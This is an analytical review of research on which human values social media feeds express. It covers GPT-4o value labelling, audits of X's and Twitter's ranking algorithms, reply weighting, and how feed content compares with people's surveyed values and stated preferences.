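The values people see in a post also depend on their own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly raters held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than other raters to see hedonism and stimulation. Different raters could therefore judge the same feed to be more or less hedonistic.

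Off-the-shelf GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, as measured by rank correlation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, however, found the model's scores closer to the consensus than a typical rater's. Both findings can be true because the studies used different instructions and different measures. A labeller can keep its average error small by giving 0 to the many values that a post doesn't express. Rank correlation depends more on whether the labeller correctly orders the few values that are present.

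### Predicting what each person will see

Epstein and colleagues treated the disagreement as information about the raters and built a model that predicts how a particular person would label a post. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 600 posts on which raters had agreed unusually closely. After this step alone, the model predicted a person's ratings about as well as the average of eight or more other people's ratings did.

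They then needed a quick way to find out which values a new person sees in posts. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all nineteen values. The researchers used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the main patterns in their disagreements, then chose the 25 questions that best captured those patterns. One asks how much the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism. Another asks whether a video of a couple reunited with their missing cat reflects stimulation.

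A new user answers the 25 questions once. For each value, a separate model combines those answers with the trained GPT-4o's score to predict how that user would rate a post. The largest adjustments were to humility, caring and dependability, which were also the values people disagreed about most. None of the 25 questions covers humility or dependability, so the model has to adjust those scores using answers about other values.

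The personalised model is useful for a feed that lets users ask for more caring posts, because it can use each user's own idea of caring. But anyone measuring how much caring a feed or training set contains still has to choose whose reading to use, or report how much the answer varies between groups of readers. Even the personalised model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.334 with people's ratings.

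### What labelling errors do to the common guess

According to the text of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o did worse than individual raters only on stimulation, hedonism and achievement, the three values in the common guess. But the detailed results in the appendix don't quite match this. The table gives the average distance between individual raters and the consensus of the other raters, and between GPT-4o and the consensus of all the raters.

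| Value | Individual rater's error | GPT-4o's error |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Hedonism | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.31 |

According to these figures, the third value is personal security, and GPT-4o did better than the raters on hedonism. On a second measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, GPT-4o did worse than the raters only on personal security. The text probably reverses the hedonism result, since the largest of the three gaps it reports, 0.21, is exactly the size of GPT-4o's advantage on hedonism.

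The direction of GPT-4o's errors matters more than their size. Errors in both directions largely cancel out when researchers average over many posts, but a tendency to score stimulation too high would raise the average. Stimulation's average score in the X feeds was only about 1.0, and GPT-4o's typical error on that value is about the same size, so a consistent upward bias could account for much of stimulation's apparent strength.

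Epstein and colleagues provide some evidence about the direction in which GPT-4o's scores differ from people's. Before recruiting raters, they had GPT-4o score posts to find examples of rare values. People gave the posts it scored 4 or higher on stimulation an average of only 1.24 for that value. The corresponding averages were 1.25 for achievement, 2.46 for hedonism and 2.55 for caring. Across all nineteen values, people gave an average of 1.2 to the posts that GPT-4o had scored highly on a personal value, and 1.9 to those it had scored highly on a social one.

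This suggests that GPT-4o overstates personal values more than social ones, which would exaggerate the gap between them in the X feeds. But the figures can't be used to correct the X results, because the researchers deliberately made this first round of scoring generous. They also told GPT-4o to count posts that opposed a value as well as posts that supported it, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues told it to count only support.

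The evidence therefore supports the common guess more strongly for personal values in general than for hedonism and stimulation in particular. GPT-4o's labels on X and human annotations on TikTok both lean towards personal values, and the Instagram study also found an orientation towards the self. The evidence that hedonism and stimulation come first depends on a language model's labels. On TikTok, a different model also ranked those two values first, but human annotators did not. The evidence for achievement is stronger, at least in videos by influencers for young people.

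### Expressing a value and holding it

Even perfect labels would describe posts and not the people who wrote them. An angry post about burglaries that demands more police may score high on societal security whether its author is frightened, dislikes the mayor, or has noticed that posts about crime get replies. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues label posts by their text, images and links. They don't consider who posted them, though they acknowledge that the poster's identity can change a post's meaning.

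Whether such a post scores high at all depends on the labelling rules. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed GPT-4o a post they had scored by hand, in which someone filming civilians under sniper fire mentions being in a lot of danger. They gave it 6 for caring and 5 for equality, but 0 for both personal and societal security. Another labeller might reasonably think a plea from someone in danger shows that they value safety. One of the 25 questions Epstein and colleagues used was whether news of an arrest over an ice hockey player's death reflects personal security. They included it because people disagreed on the answer.

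Some researchers record separately whether a post mentions a value and whether it supports that value. Borenstein (2025), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, does this for 9 million posts and comments from 11,616 of Reddit's most popular communities. Epstein and colleagues report that this work found strong opposition to conformity in communities for vegans and people who want to abolish the monarchy. Counting mentions alone could make such communities appear to value conformity.

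Public statements of support are also imperfect evidence of what someone values. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues point out that many influencers make their living from attention. A video about winning may therefore reveal more about what attracts viewers than about what the person in it values. Hallinan, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose to study New Year's resolutions in *The value(s) of social media rituals* because people use them to say what they think is worthwhile. Resolutions are more direct evidence, but people who post them also know that others will read them.

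Counting posts also gives more weight to people who post more. Suppose that in a group of fifty people, one posts fifty clips of her workouts and the others each post one picture of their families. Just over half of the group's posts then express achievement, but only one person made them.

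## Which values ranking algorithms add and remove

The values common in a feed may come from the accounts a user follows rather than from the ranking algorithm. To isolate the ranking's effect, researchers need to know which posts the algorithm could have shown but didn't. On X, the "Following" feed provides such a baseline.

### What X raised and lowered in autumn 2024

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American X users. Quotas kept the sample close to the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected the feeds in September and October 2024. The group's personalised labelling model then scored each post on the nineteen Schwartz values by predicting how a particular user would read it.

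The researchers treated posts from followed accounts as the inventory and used regression to find which values were associated with promotion from it into the "For You" feed. A positive coefficient means that posts expressing more of a value were more likely to be promoted, and a negative one means they were less likely.

| Group or value | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| **Conservation** | +0.133 |
| **Openness to change** | +0.034 |
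| **Self-enhancement** | −0.036 |
| **Self-transcendence** | −0.054 |
| Conformity to rules | +0.023 |
| Societal security | +0.021 |
| Tradition | +0.017 |
| Protection of nature | −0.003 |
| Universal concern | −0.006 |
| Dependability | −0.009 |
| Caring | −0.012 |

The useful information in the table is the sign of each coefficient and the order within each part. The coefficients are not percentages, and 0.133 and 0.023 are not on a common scale because the group figures and single-value figures were calculated differently. "Conservation" is Schwartz's term for a group of values that includes conformity to rules, not a political label. A left-wing post demanding that a president obey the courts expresses conformity in this sense.

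Whether X's ranking appears to favour individualist or collectivist values depends on how finely the values are sorted, so this result is a poor basis for saying that X favours individualism. When Epstein and colleagues sorted values into only two categories, individualist values (openness to change and self-enhancement) had a coefficient of +0.023 and collectivist values (conservation and self-transcendence) had +0.002. But each category contains one group that the ranking raised and one that it lowered. Averaging the four group coefficients within these categories reverses the order, with about +0.039 for the collectivist groups and −0.001 for the individualist ones. The two-category coefficients don't have to equal these averages, because one post can express values from several groups.

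The figures for individual values are not fully independent of one another. Many values tend to appear together in posts, so the researchers condensed the nineteen scores into four principal components, which are weighted combinations of values. They ran the regression on those four and calculated the nineteen coefficients from the results. The components keep about 90% of the variation in the scores, but values that usually appear together get similar coefficients. If most posts about obeying rules are also about public safety, the researchers can hardly tell from this method which of the two the ranking favours.

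The dates also matter because the team collected these feeds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. The election affected both the inventory and the feed, so an increase in posts about crime and borders can't by itself explain the difference between them. The election could still explain some of the difference if it made people more likely to react to such posts, because X's system learns from reactions.

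The comparison is also limited to posts from followed accounts. Posts from strangers, which appear in the "For You" feed too, could express quite different values that the coefficients would not reflect.

### How the changes compare with users' own values

The participants also answered a questionnaire about their values. For each person, the researchers put the nineteen values in order of their importance to that person. They compared this order with two others, one based on how common the values were in posts from accounts the person followed and one based on how much the ranking raised or lowered them. A rank correlation of −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

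The average correlation was +0.302 for posts from followed accounts, with no difference between the parties. For amplification it was −0.150. People mostly follow accounts whose posts reflect their values, and the ranking then slightly favors posts that go against those values. The negative correlation doesn't mean that the feed as a whole contradicts what a user cares about, since the ranking starts from a pool of posts that suits them fairly well.

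| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What users thought the algorithm amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |

The result for Democrats held up in the preregistered replication. The result for Republicans was close to zero both times and changed sign, so the claim that X amplifies content that conflicts with its users' values is better supported for Democrats than for users in general. Members of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm aligned with their values.

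X's ranking can match one party's values better than the other's even if X treats both parties the same way. Suppose there were only four values and the ranking favoured them in the same order for everyone: conformity to rules, tradition, universal concern, caring. A user whose own order is caring, universal concern, tradition, conformity to rules would have a correlation of −1 with the ranking. A user whose order is tradition, conformity to rules, caring, universal concern would have a correlation of +0.6.

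### Replies as a possible cause

X learns from what its users do, so it seems odd that X would tilt feeds against their values. To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined what people did on X in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected, and calculated how well the values associated with each action matched the users' own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | +0.408 | +0.284 |
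| Like | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Users were clearly more likely to like and repost posts that matched their values. Replies are the exception, though the correlation between replies and shared values is negative only for Democrats. Stanford's own news summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which isn't right for likes and reposts.

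The researchers' proposed explanation is a feedback loop that depends on how heavily X weights replies. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. In the proposed loop, a user replies to a post she objects to, and X's model learns that she replies to such posts. Because replies are weighted so heavily, the model ranks those posts higher, and she sees more of them.

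A rare action can matter a great deal at that weight. Suppose a user's only actions are 932 likes and 68 replies. If both count equally, replies contribute 7% of the total. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, replies contribute 66%. If it counts ten times as much, as in the August 2026 weights, they contribute 42%. This is only a rough illustration, because X applies its weights to predicted probabilities, not past actions.

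The data behind the loop are limited. The users viewed posts 31,536 times, but the analysis of their own engagement uses 961 actions by 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of those actions, there were about 65, split between two parties. The researchers also didn't observe X's model learning from a reply, or anyone's feed changing after one.

The loop doesn't explain the Republican results well either. In the main study, all three kinds of action by Republicans were positively aligned with their values, but the amplification they got was slightly negative. Giving more weight to one positively aligned action than another shouldn't produce a negative result. X also predicts clicks and viewing time, which the study didn't record. Those might explain the negative figure, or the true figure may be zero.

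Epstein and colleagues write in the paper that their findings are consistent with this account and that future work must test it causally, with more data. This cautious wording fits the evidence better than that of Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, where members of the team call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun".

The supply of posts may also explain the party gap. The researchers also looked at the total likes, reposts and replies that posts received from everyone on X, and the values associated with these totals matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Democrats may therefore see more posts that they object to, whatever their habits. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said the gap could reflect a difference in what people encounter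 or in how they react, and declined to choose between the two.

The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study, he said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies led to more of it. He added that this was no longer true, according to 404 Media. In July 2026, X had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

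Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) covered the July announcement, in which Bier called the change a small tweak to show people's posts to their mutuals (users who follow each other). As JOPR explains, when a mutual writes an original post, the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 rather than multiplying it by 15. The resulting weight is 20, four times the usual one.

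With the normal weights, the invented choir photo scored 0.0766 and the invented complaint about cyclists scored 0.0998. After the change, a choir photo posted by a mutual gets 0.2 points instead of 0.05 for its 1% chance of a reply, which raises its score to 0.2266, well ahead of a stranger's complaint. But if mutuals wrote both posts, the complaint scores 0.5498 and leads by more than before. The change favours mutuals over strangers, and among mutuals it increases the advantage of posts that provoke replies. It would reduce ragebait if most ragebait comes from strangers, which is plausible, but Bier's figure is a statement by a former executive and not a published measurement.

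X has since added a further rule on replies. According to Mick, the December 2026 code checks whether a post is labelled as fishing for replies, and X says that predicted replies don't count towards the rank of a post with that label. One of the rule's switches is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be in force yet. Either way, the autumn 2024 coefficients come from a system that treated replies differently from the current one, and nobody has repeated the measurement since the changes.

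### Anger and hostility

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each one: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. An overlay hid the page during collection so that users didn't see the tweets in advance.

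The users then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents. The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets' ratings varied.

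| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm raised expressed anger about twice as much as expressed sadness (+0.22) or anxiety (+0.23). GPT-4's labels of the tweets gave similar results. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed people return to a platform that makes them feel good. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, including happiness (+0.12).

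Users barely preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's internal experiments had nonetheless found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic timeline. This is a real example of the gap Kleinberg and colleagues describe in theory, where people use a feed more without valuing what they see. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' ratings, anger and hostility fell, though mostly because fewer tweets came from the other political side.

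The sample was younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more Democratic (56%, against 43% in a national election survey). People may also misjudge the anger of authors they disagree with, although the agreement with GPT-4 makes this a less likely explanation for the result. The audit covers a single moment, so it misses any anger that authors had already learned to add.

Anger isn't one of the nineteen values, but angry posts can express them. An angry post about a burglary expresses security, one about an unfair trial expresses universal concern, and one about an insult to the writer's religion expresses tradition. The anger that Milli and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with the rise in conservation values that Epstein and colleagues found a year and a half later. For example, a post demanding punishment for a rule-breaker is often angry and also supports conformity. Neither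 team measured emotions and values in the same posts, so it is unknown whether such posts account for both findings.

### TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

No audit of another large platform appears to have compared the basic values in its feed with a baseline. Recent audits mostly deal with politics or extremism.

Researchers created 323 automated TikTok accounts to act as users around the 2024 US election, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. The researchers decided how each account behaved, so differences in what the accounts were shown can't come from differences in users' tastes. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, explained that earlier work on YouTube had struggled to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. But a video's political slant doesn't reveal the values it appeals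 to. A video attacking the Democrats might appeal to public safety, personal freedom or religious tradition. An automated account also has no values of its own, so this method can't show whether a feed suits the person using it.

Researchers debate whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme channels. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, describes an early audit in which the platform often guided viewers of milder channels to more extreme ones. It also covers evidence that YouTube began to discourage extreme content in some contexts after changing its algorithm around 2019. Milli and colleagues add that many viewers reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so extreme viewing histories alone don't show that the ranking algorithm is responsible.

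Research on Facebook comes a little closer to measuring values. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by what they said they wanted reduced this effect. Favouring one's own group partly resembles caring, which Schwartz defines as devotion to that group. But the study measured who wrote the posts, not what the posts expressed. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram and a study of X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) both examined users' political attitudes.

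The TikTok videos that human annotators labelled for values don't fill this gap, because they came from influencers' own pages and not from feeds.

The evidence that ranking raises conservation values therefore comes from one platform in one country, over a few weeks in 2024 and in a replication. The finding may not hold on TikTok, where people mostly watch videos from strangers and replies may matter much less.

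### Common in the feed, but not necessarily added

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values in "For You" feeds, while Epstein and colleagues found that the ranking mainly raised conservation values. These results can both be true, because the first is about how common values were in the feeds and the second is about how much the ranking amplified them.

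In the first study's feeds, hedonism had a strength of 8.86 and the average social value had a strength of 1.55. If the ranking had doubled the strength of a typical social value, that value would have started at about 0.8 and would still be less than a fifth as strong as hedonism in the feed. A user would notice the jokes and holiday videos but couldn't detect the doubling without a baseline.

Posts from strangers may also contribute to the feed's hedonism. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured everything in the "For You" feed except advertisements, whereas the coefficients cover only how posts from followed accounts are selected. If the retrieval model tends to bring in entertaining posts from strangers, those posts would add hedonism without affecting the coefficients. Nobody has tested this. A good test would need a baseline for strangers' posts, which is harder to define because the algorithm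 can draw on nearly everything on X.

The results may differ partly because the studies labeled values differently and collected feeds at different times. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected their feeds in July 2025, about eight months after the election, and labeled them with off-the-shelf GPT-4o, which may overstate stimulation. The later study used a model trained on human ratings.

Another experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues weakly suggests that the ranking does favour stimulation and hedonism. In March 2025 they showed 141 X users pairs of feeds, both made from the user's own "For You" posts. One feed kept X's order and the other put posts expressing a particular value first. Users had to say which feed contained more of that value. If X's order already favoured the value, the feeds would be hard to tell apart.

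| Value used for sorting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | 67% |
| Hedonism | 69% |
| Achievement | 87% |
| Caring | 90% |
| Conformity to rules | 94% |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that feeds sorted by openness values may have been hard to recognise because X had already selected for those values. But people also found some values harder to understand than others, and only 18 comparisons involved stimulation. Conformity to rules is a more serious problem for this explanation. It had the highest coefficient of the single values that Epstein and colleagues report, so X's ranking should already have favoured it and made a feed sorted by it look like X's own. Yet users nearly always told the two feeds apart, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A feed sorted by a rare value probably looks unusual even if X's ranking has already raised that value a little, so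 the test mostly measures how common a value is.

### Stimulation, hedonism and achievement

In the text of their paper, Epstein and colleagues give coefficients for seven of the nineteen values, but not for stimulation, hedonism or achievement, the three in the common guess. They report that conservation values had the highest coefficients, so X raised conformity to rules more than it raised any of those three. Beyond that, the best guide is how X's ranking affected the broader groups those three values belong to.

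The case for an increase is strongest for stimulation. It was the second most prominent value in the X feeds, and its group, openness to change, rose slightly (+0.034). But that group also includes self-direction of thought and action, so posts in which people defend their own opinions could have produced the whole increase without any added excitement or novelty. It is reasonable to think that X added a little stimulation in 2024, but the evidence is too weak to be confident.

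The group results don't show whether ranking increased or reduced hedonism, because it is on the border between openness to change, which rose, and self-enhancement, which fell. Hedonism may be the most common value in "For You" feeds, though GPT-4o's labels are in doubt, and it is unclear whether ranking is the reason.

The guess looks weakest for achievement. Human annotators found achievement more often than any other value in influencers' TikTok videos, but X's ranking reduced self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement (−0.036). That group also includes dominance, resources and face, so the ranking could have reduced posts about power and wealth without changing the amount of achievement. Even then, X would not have been adding achievement to people's feeds.

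## What people say they value and want to see

Judging whether feeds over-represent a value requires knowing how much people care about it. Surveys are the obvious baseline. They largely agree on the broad order of people's values, which differs from the order feeds show, though survey answers also have weaknesses.

### Which values people rate highest

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) combined representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries. Respondents rated values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The questionnaire used Schwartz's older list of ten values, in which benevolence covers caring and dependability, universalism covers universal concern, tolerance and protection of nature, and power covers dominance and resources. The table also gives the ratings of students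 at five American universities between 1989 and 1995.

| Value | 13 countries: rating | Rank | US students: rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 1 | 4.70 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 2= | 4.37 | 4 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 2= | 3.77 | 7 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4 | 3.86 | 6 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 5 | 4.18 | 5 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 6 | 4.54 | 2 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 7 | 4.52 | 3 |
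| Stimulation | 3.08 | 8 | 3.53 | 8 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 9 | 2.87 | 9 |
| Power | 2.35 | 10 | 2.67 | 10 |

Achievement, hedonism and stimulation, which people commonly link to feeds, all fall in the lower half of the international ranking. That ranking is fairly stable. Teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 produced nearly the same order, and each of the 13 countries' ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the average of the others. The main exceptions were samples of black Africans in countries such as Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, who put conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that growing up in very large households may explain this.

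American students are a different kind of exception. They ranked achievement second and hedonism third, so a feed full of both would misrepresent them less than it would misrepresent the 13 countries. This matters because most of the research on values in feeds recruited Americans. But students from the early 1990s don't represent American adults today well.

The first re-ranking experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues provides a closer baseline. In March 2025, 141 American X users filled in the 57-portrait questionnaire. The researchers picked out each person's four highest-rated values, skipping any that no post in the person's feed expressed, and counted how many users had each of the nineteen values among their four.

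| Value | Users with it among their four |
|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 60% |
| Self-direction of action | 50% |
| Universal concern | 39% |
| Societal security | 32% |
| Caring | 28% |
| Hedonism | 28% |
| Achievement | 21% |
| Stimulation | 13% |
| Tradition | 12% |
| Dominance | 3% |

Hedonism ties for fifth and stimulation ranks eleventh, but they were the two strongest values in the feeds that the same team collected from other users four months later. The feeds therefore seem to over-represent stimulation heavily and hedonism somewhat less, if GPT-4o's labels are right, though they may overstate stimulation.

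Universal concern may be the most clearly under-represented value. It ranks third among these users, but human annotators found it in fewer than 5% of influencers' TikTok videos. Part of that gap must come from the choice of accounts, since people rarely follow skincare influencers, for example, for their views on equal justice.

### Importance and frequency

A rating of 4.72 for benevolence and a count of caring in 21% of videos have no common unit. The rating measures how much a value matters to someone relative to their other values. The count also depends on how often people have occasion to express the value, and on whether the occasion makes a good post. A mother may care about her children's safety more than anything else but post about it only once in ten years, after an accident.

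One action can also serve several values. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of going to church, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A photo from the church steps could therefore add to the counts for all four expressed values, although the person who posted it may have gone for only one of them.

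So only the rank orders can be compared, and a difference in rank does not measure the size of the gap. Stimulation may rank second in feeds and eleventh among users' top values, but that does not mean feeds contain five times too much of it.

Even ranks can mislead if two studies divide the values differently. Annotators found self-direction of action in 26% of the TikTok videos and self-direction of thought in 23%, both behind achievement at 36%. The older list combines the two kinds of self-direction into one value, which would appear in between 26% and 49% of the videos and might rank first. Merging values doesn't raise survey ratings in this way, because the rating of a merged value is an average of its parts.

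Average ratings of a value are hard to compare even between survey samples. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the 57-portrait questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. Their results support comparing the order of the nineteen values across groups, but they warn that comparing a value's average rating between groups can give a biased answer.

### Who writes the posts

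A collection of posts gives more weight to people who post often, unlike a survey, which counts each person once. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), the Pew Research Center found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote about 80% of all tweets by American adults. Users as a whole were younger, better educated and more likely to be Democrats than the public. The platform has changed a lot since then, including its ownership, so the 80% figure is probably out of date.

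Concentrated posting distorts the picture only if heavy posters express different values from everyone else. Suppose heavy posters are 10% of people but write 80% of posts, and 30% of their posts express achievement, compared with 10% of other people's. Then 26% of all posts express achievement, but the figure would be 12% if each person counted equally. The two figures would be the same if both groups expressed achievement in the same share of their posts.

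Pew did not measure Schwartz values, so the size of this effect is unknown, but age differences suggest its direction. Schwartz and Bardi found that students rated stimulation 0.51 points higher than teachers did, hedonism 0.41 higher and achievement 0.17 higher, and rated security and tradition lower. Students and teachers differ in more than age, but if the people who post most are young, their posts may lean towards the values in the common guess before any algorithm ranks them.

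### Feeds ranked by values people chose

If people's stated values differ from what their feeds express, building them a different feed is one way to find out whether they want it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested whether people would notice the difference. Each of the 141 users compared a feed in X's order with one sorted by a value, once for each of their top four values.

When asked which feed contained more of a given value, users picked the feed ranked by that value in 76.1% of trials. About 37% of users got all four trials right, compared with the roughly 6% expected from guessing. This shows that the labels and sorting produce a difference people can see. The researchers didn't ask which feed people would rather read, so the result doesn't show that they liked the value-ranked one better.

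A second experiment, in July 2025, gave 250 users a slider for each value, running from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The system multiplied each slider setting by a post's score for that value and added up the results. With caring at 1 and dominance at −0.5, for example, a post scoring 4 on caring and 2 on dominance gets 3 points. Depending on their group, users could move one to five sliders, or all nineteen. Those who moved only one later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

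The 47 people who had all nineteen sliders give the best view of what users ask for. The average rank correlation between their order and X's was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure shows that X's order is unrelated to these wishes, not opposed to them. It also covers only the order of posts X had already chosen, and that choice may have suited users quite well.

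The sliders changed the content of the top twenty posts as follows, measured on the same scale of value strength as before, which has a maximum of about 42.

| Value group | Average gain in strength |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 4.47 |
| Openness to change | 3.83 |
| Conservation | 1.31 |
| Self-enhancement | 1.27 |

Every group of values gained, because sorting by values pushes down posts that express none. Self-transcendence, the group that X's ranking lowered most in 2024, gained the most, and openness to change was close behind. Those users were not asking for a feed without novelty, though many of them may have wanted self-direction, which people rate highly and which belongs to the same group as stimulation.

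People's slider settings also matched their questionnaire answers only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39. Some of the mismatch is surely noise, but some of it makes sense. A man who puts his family's safety above everything may not want to read about burglaries. What people want to see is related to what they value but isn't the same, so a model trained on a feed that perfectly satisfied its users could still get their values wrong.

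### Ranking by stated preference and the risk of echo chambers

Milli and colleagues used a simpler method in an exploratory part of their Twitter audit. They re-sorted the twenty or so tweets for each user by whether that user wanted to see similar tweets, scoring yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. They then built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets, which was happier and less partisan than Twitter's.

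The timeline based on what people said they wanted was less hostile, but it also showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell because tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's timeline.

The researchers partly fixed this by changing how they broke ties. Many tweets had the same score, and when the researchers favoured those without hostility to political opponents, hostility fell a lot and readers saw no more from their own side than they did on Twitter. The researchers also had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might welcome a civil post from an opponent if the pool contained one.

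Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found no such narrowing when they asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to arrange a news feed. The resulting feeds were about as politically mixed as one ranked by engagement. One participant deliberately put Fox News and CNN side by side. However, participants arranged the feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old, using posts the researchers had balanced in advance.

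The two results are consistent if people want balance for others more than for themselves. That would be a serious problem for inferring values from stated preferences, because asking people what they want to see and asking them what people should see would lead to different feeds, and both are fair questions about values.

### What people choose and what they would ideally choose

In the first part of the same study, Kim and colleagues gave participants one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react naturally. They then showed eight similar posts and asked participants to divide ten coins among them according to what they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they did not engage more with such posts than with posts from unreliable sources.

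The researchers kept only people who had engaged with a low-quality post and then given that kind of content one coin at most, and they excluded four who showed no such gap. They did this because they wanted to interview people about the gap, so the study can't show how common it is. The timer also weakens the finding, because people had to react quickly in one task and could think in the other.

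Some participants also struggled to tell good sources from bad. Two wanted to build a trustworthy feed but ended up with one close to the engagement-ranked feed, because they didn't know the news outlets. In cases like theirs, engagement with a poor source is evidence that people don't know it is poor, rather than that they secretly prefer poor sources.

The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues is much larger and doesn't have this selection problem. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each participant then got one recommendation from the remaining ten, which was either the article the models predicted they would actually want to read most, the one they would ideally want to read most, or a random one.

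Among the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions differed, the results on seven-point scales were as follows.

| Rating after reading | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen to, so the ratings don't come only from people who were keen to read it. Those who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service. But the article people actually wanted gave them more pleasure. Pleasure is one of the nineteen values, so someone who ranks hedonism first may have little reason to object to being shown that article.

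The ideal articles weren't especially selfless either. The model for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model for actual preferences was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. Saving for retirement has more to do with security and resources than with caring. If AI developers used ideal preferences instead of clicks, they might see people as more prudent but no kinder.

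### Could people just be making themselves look good?

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, could in principle explain the whole gap between what people say they want and what their feeds show. On this view, people do want the quarrels and gossip in their feeds, but their survey answers reflect what they think they should want. Schwartz and Cieciuch acknowledge that people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so their answer scale has four grades of similarity and only two of dissimilarity.

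Schwartz and Bardi argue that value ratings reflect real priorities. The ratings correlate with behaviour in the expected ways, including how people vote, what careers they choose and whether they cooperate. In studies in Finland and Israel, people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably did not consistently rate the top-ranked values higher.

Both points concern differences between people, but the baseline depends on averages. If everyone exaggerated their benevolence by one point on the rating scale, the average would be too high. The people with the highest ratings would still be the most helpful, and a test for self-flattery would find nothing, because everyone would be flattering themselves equally.

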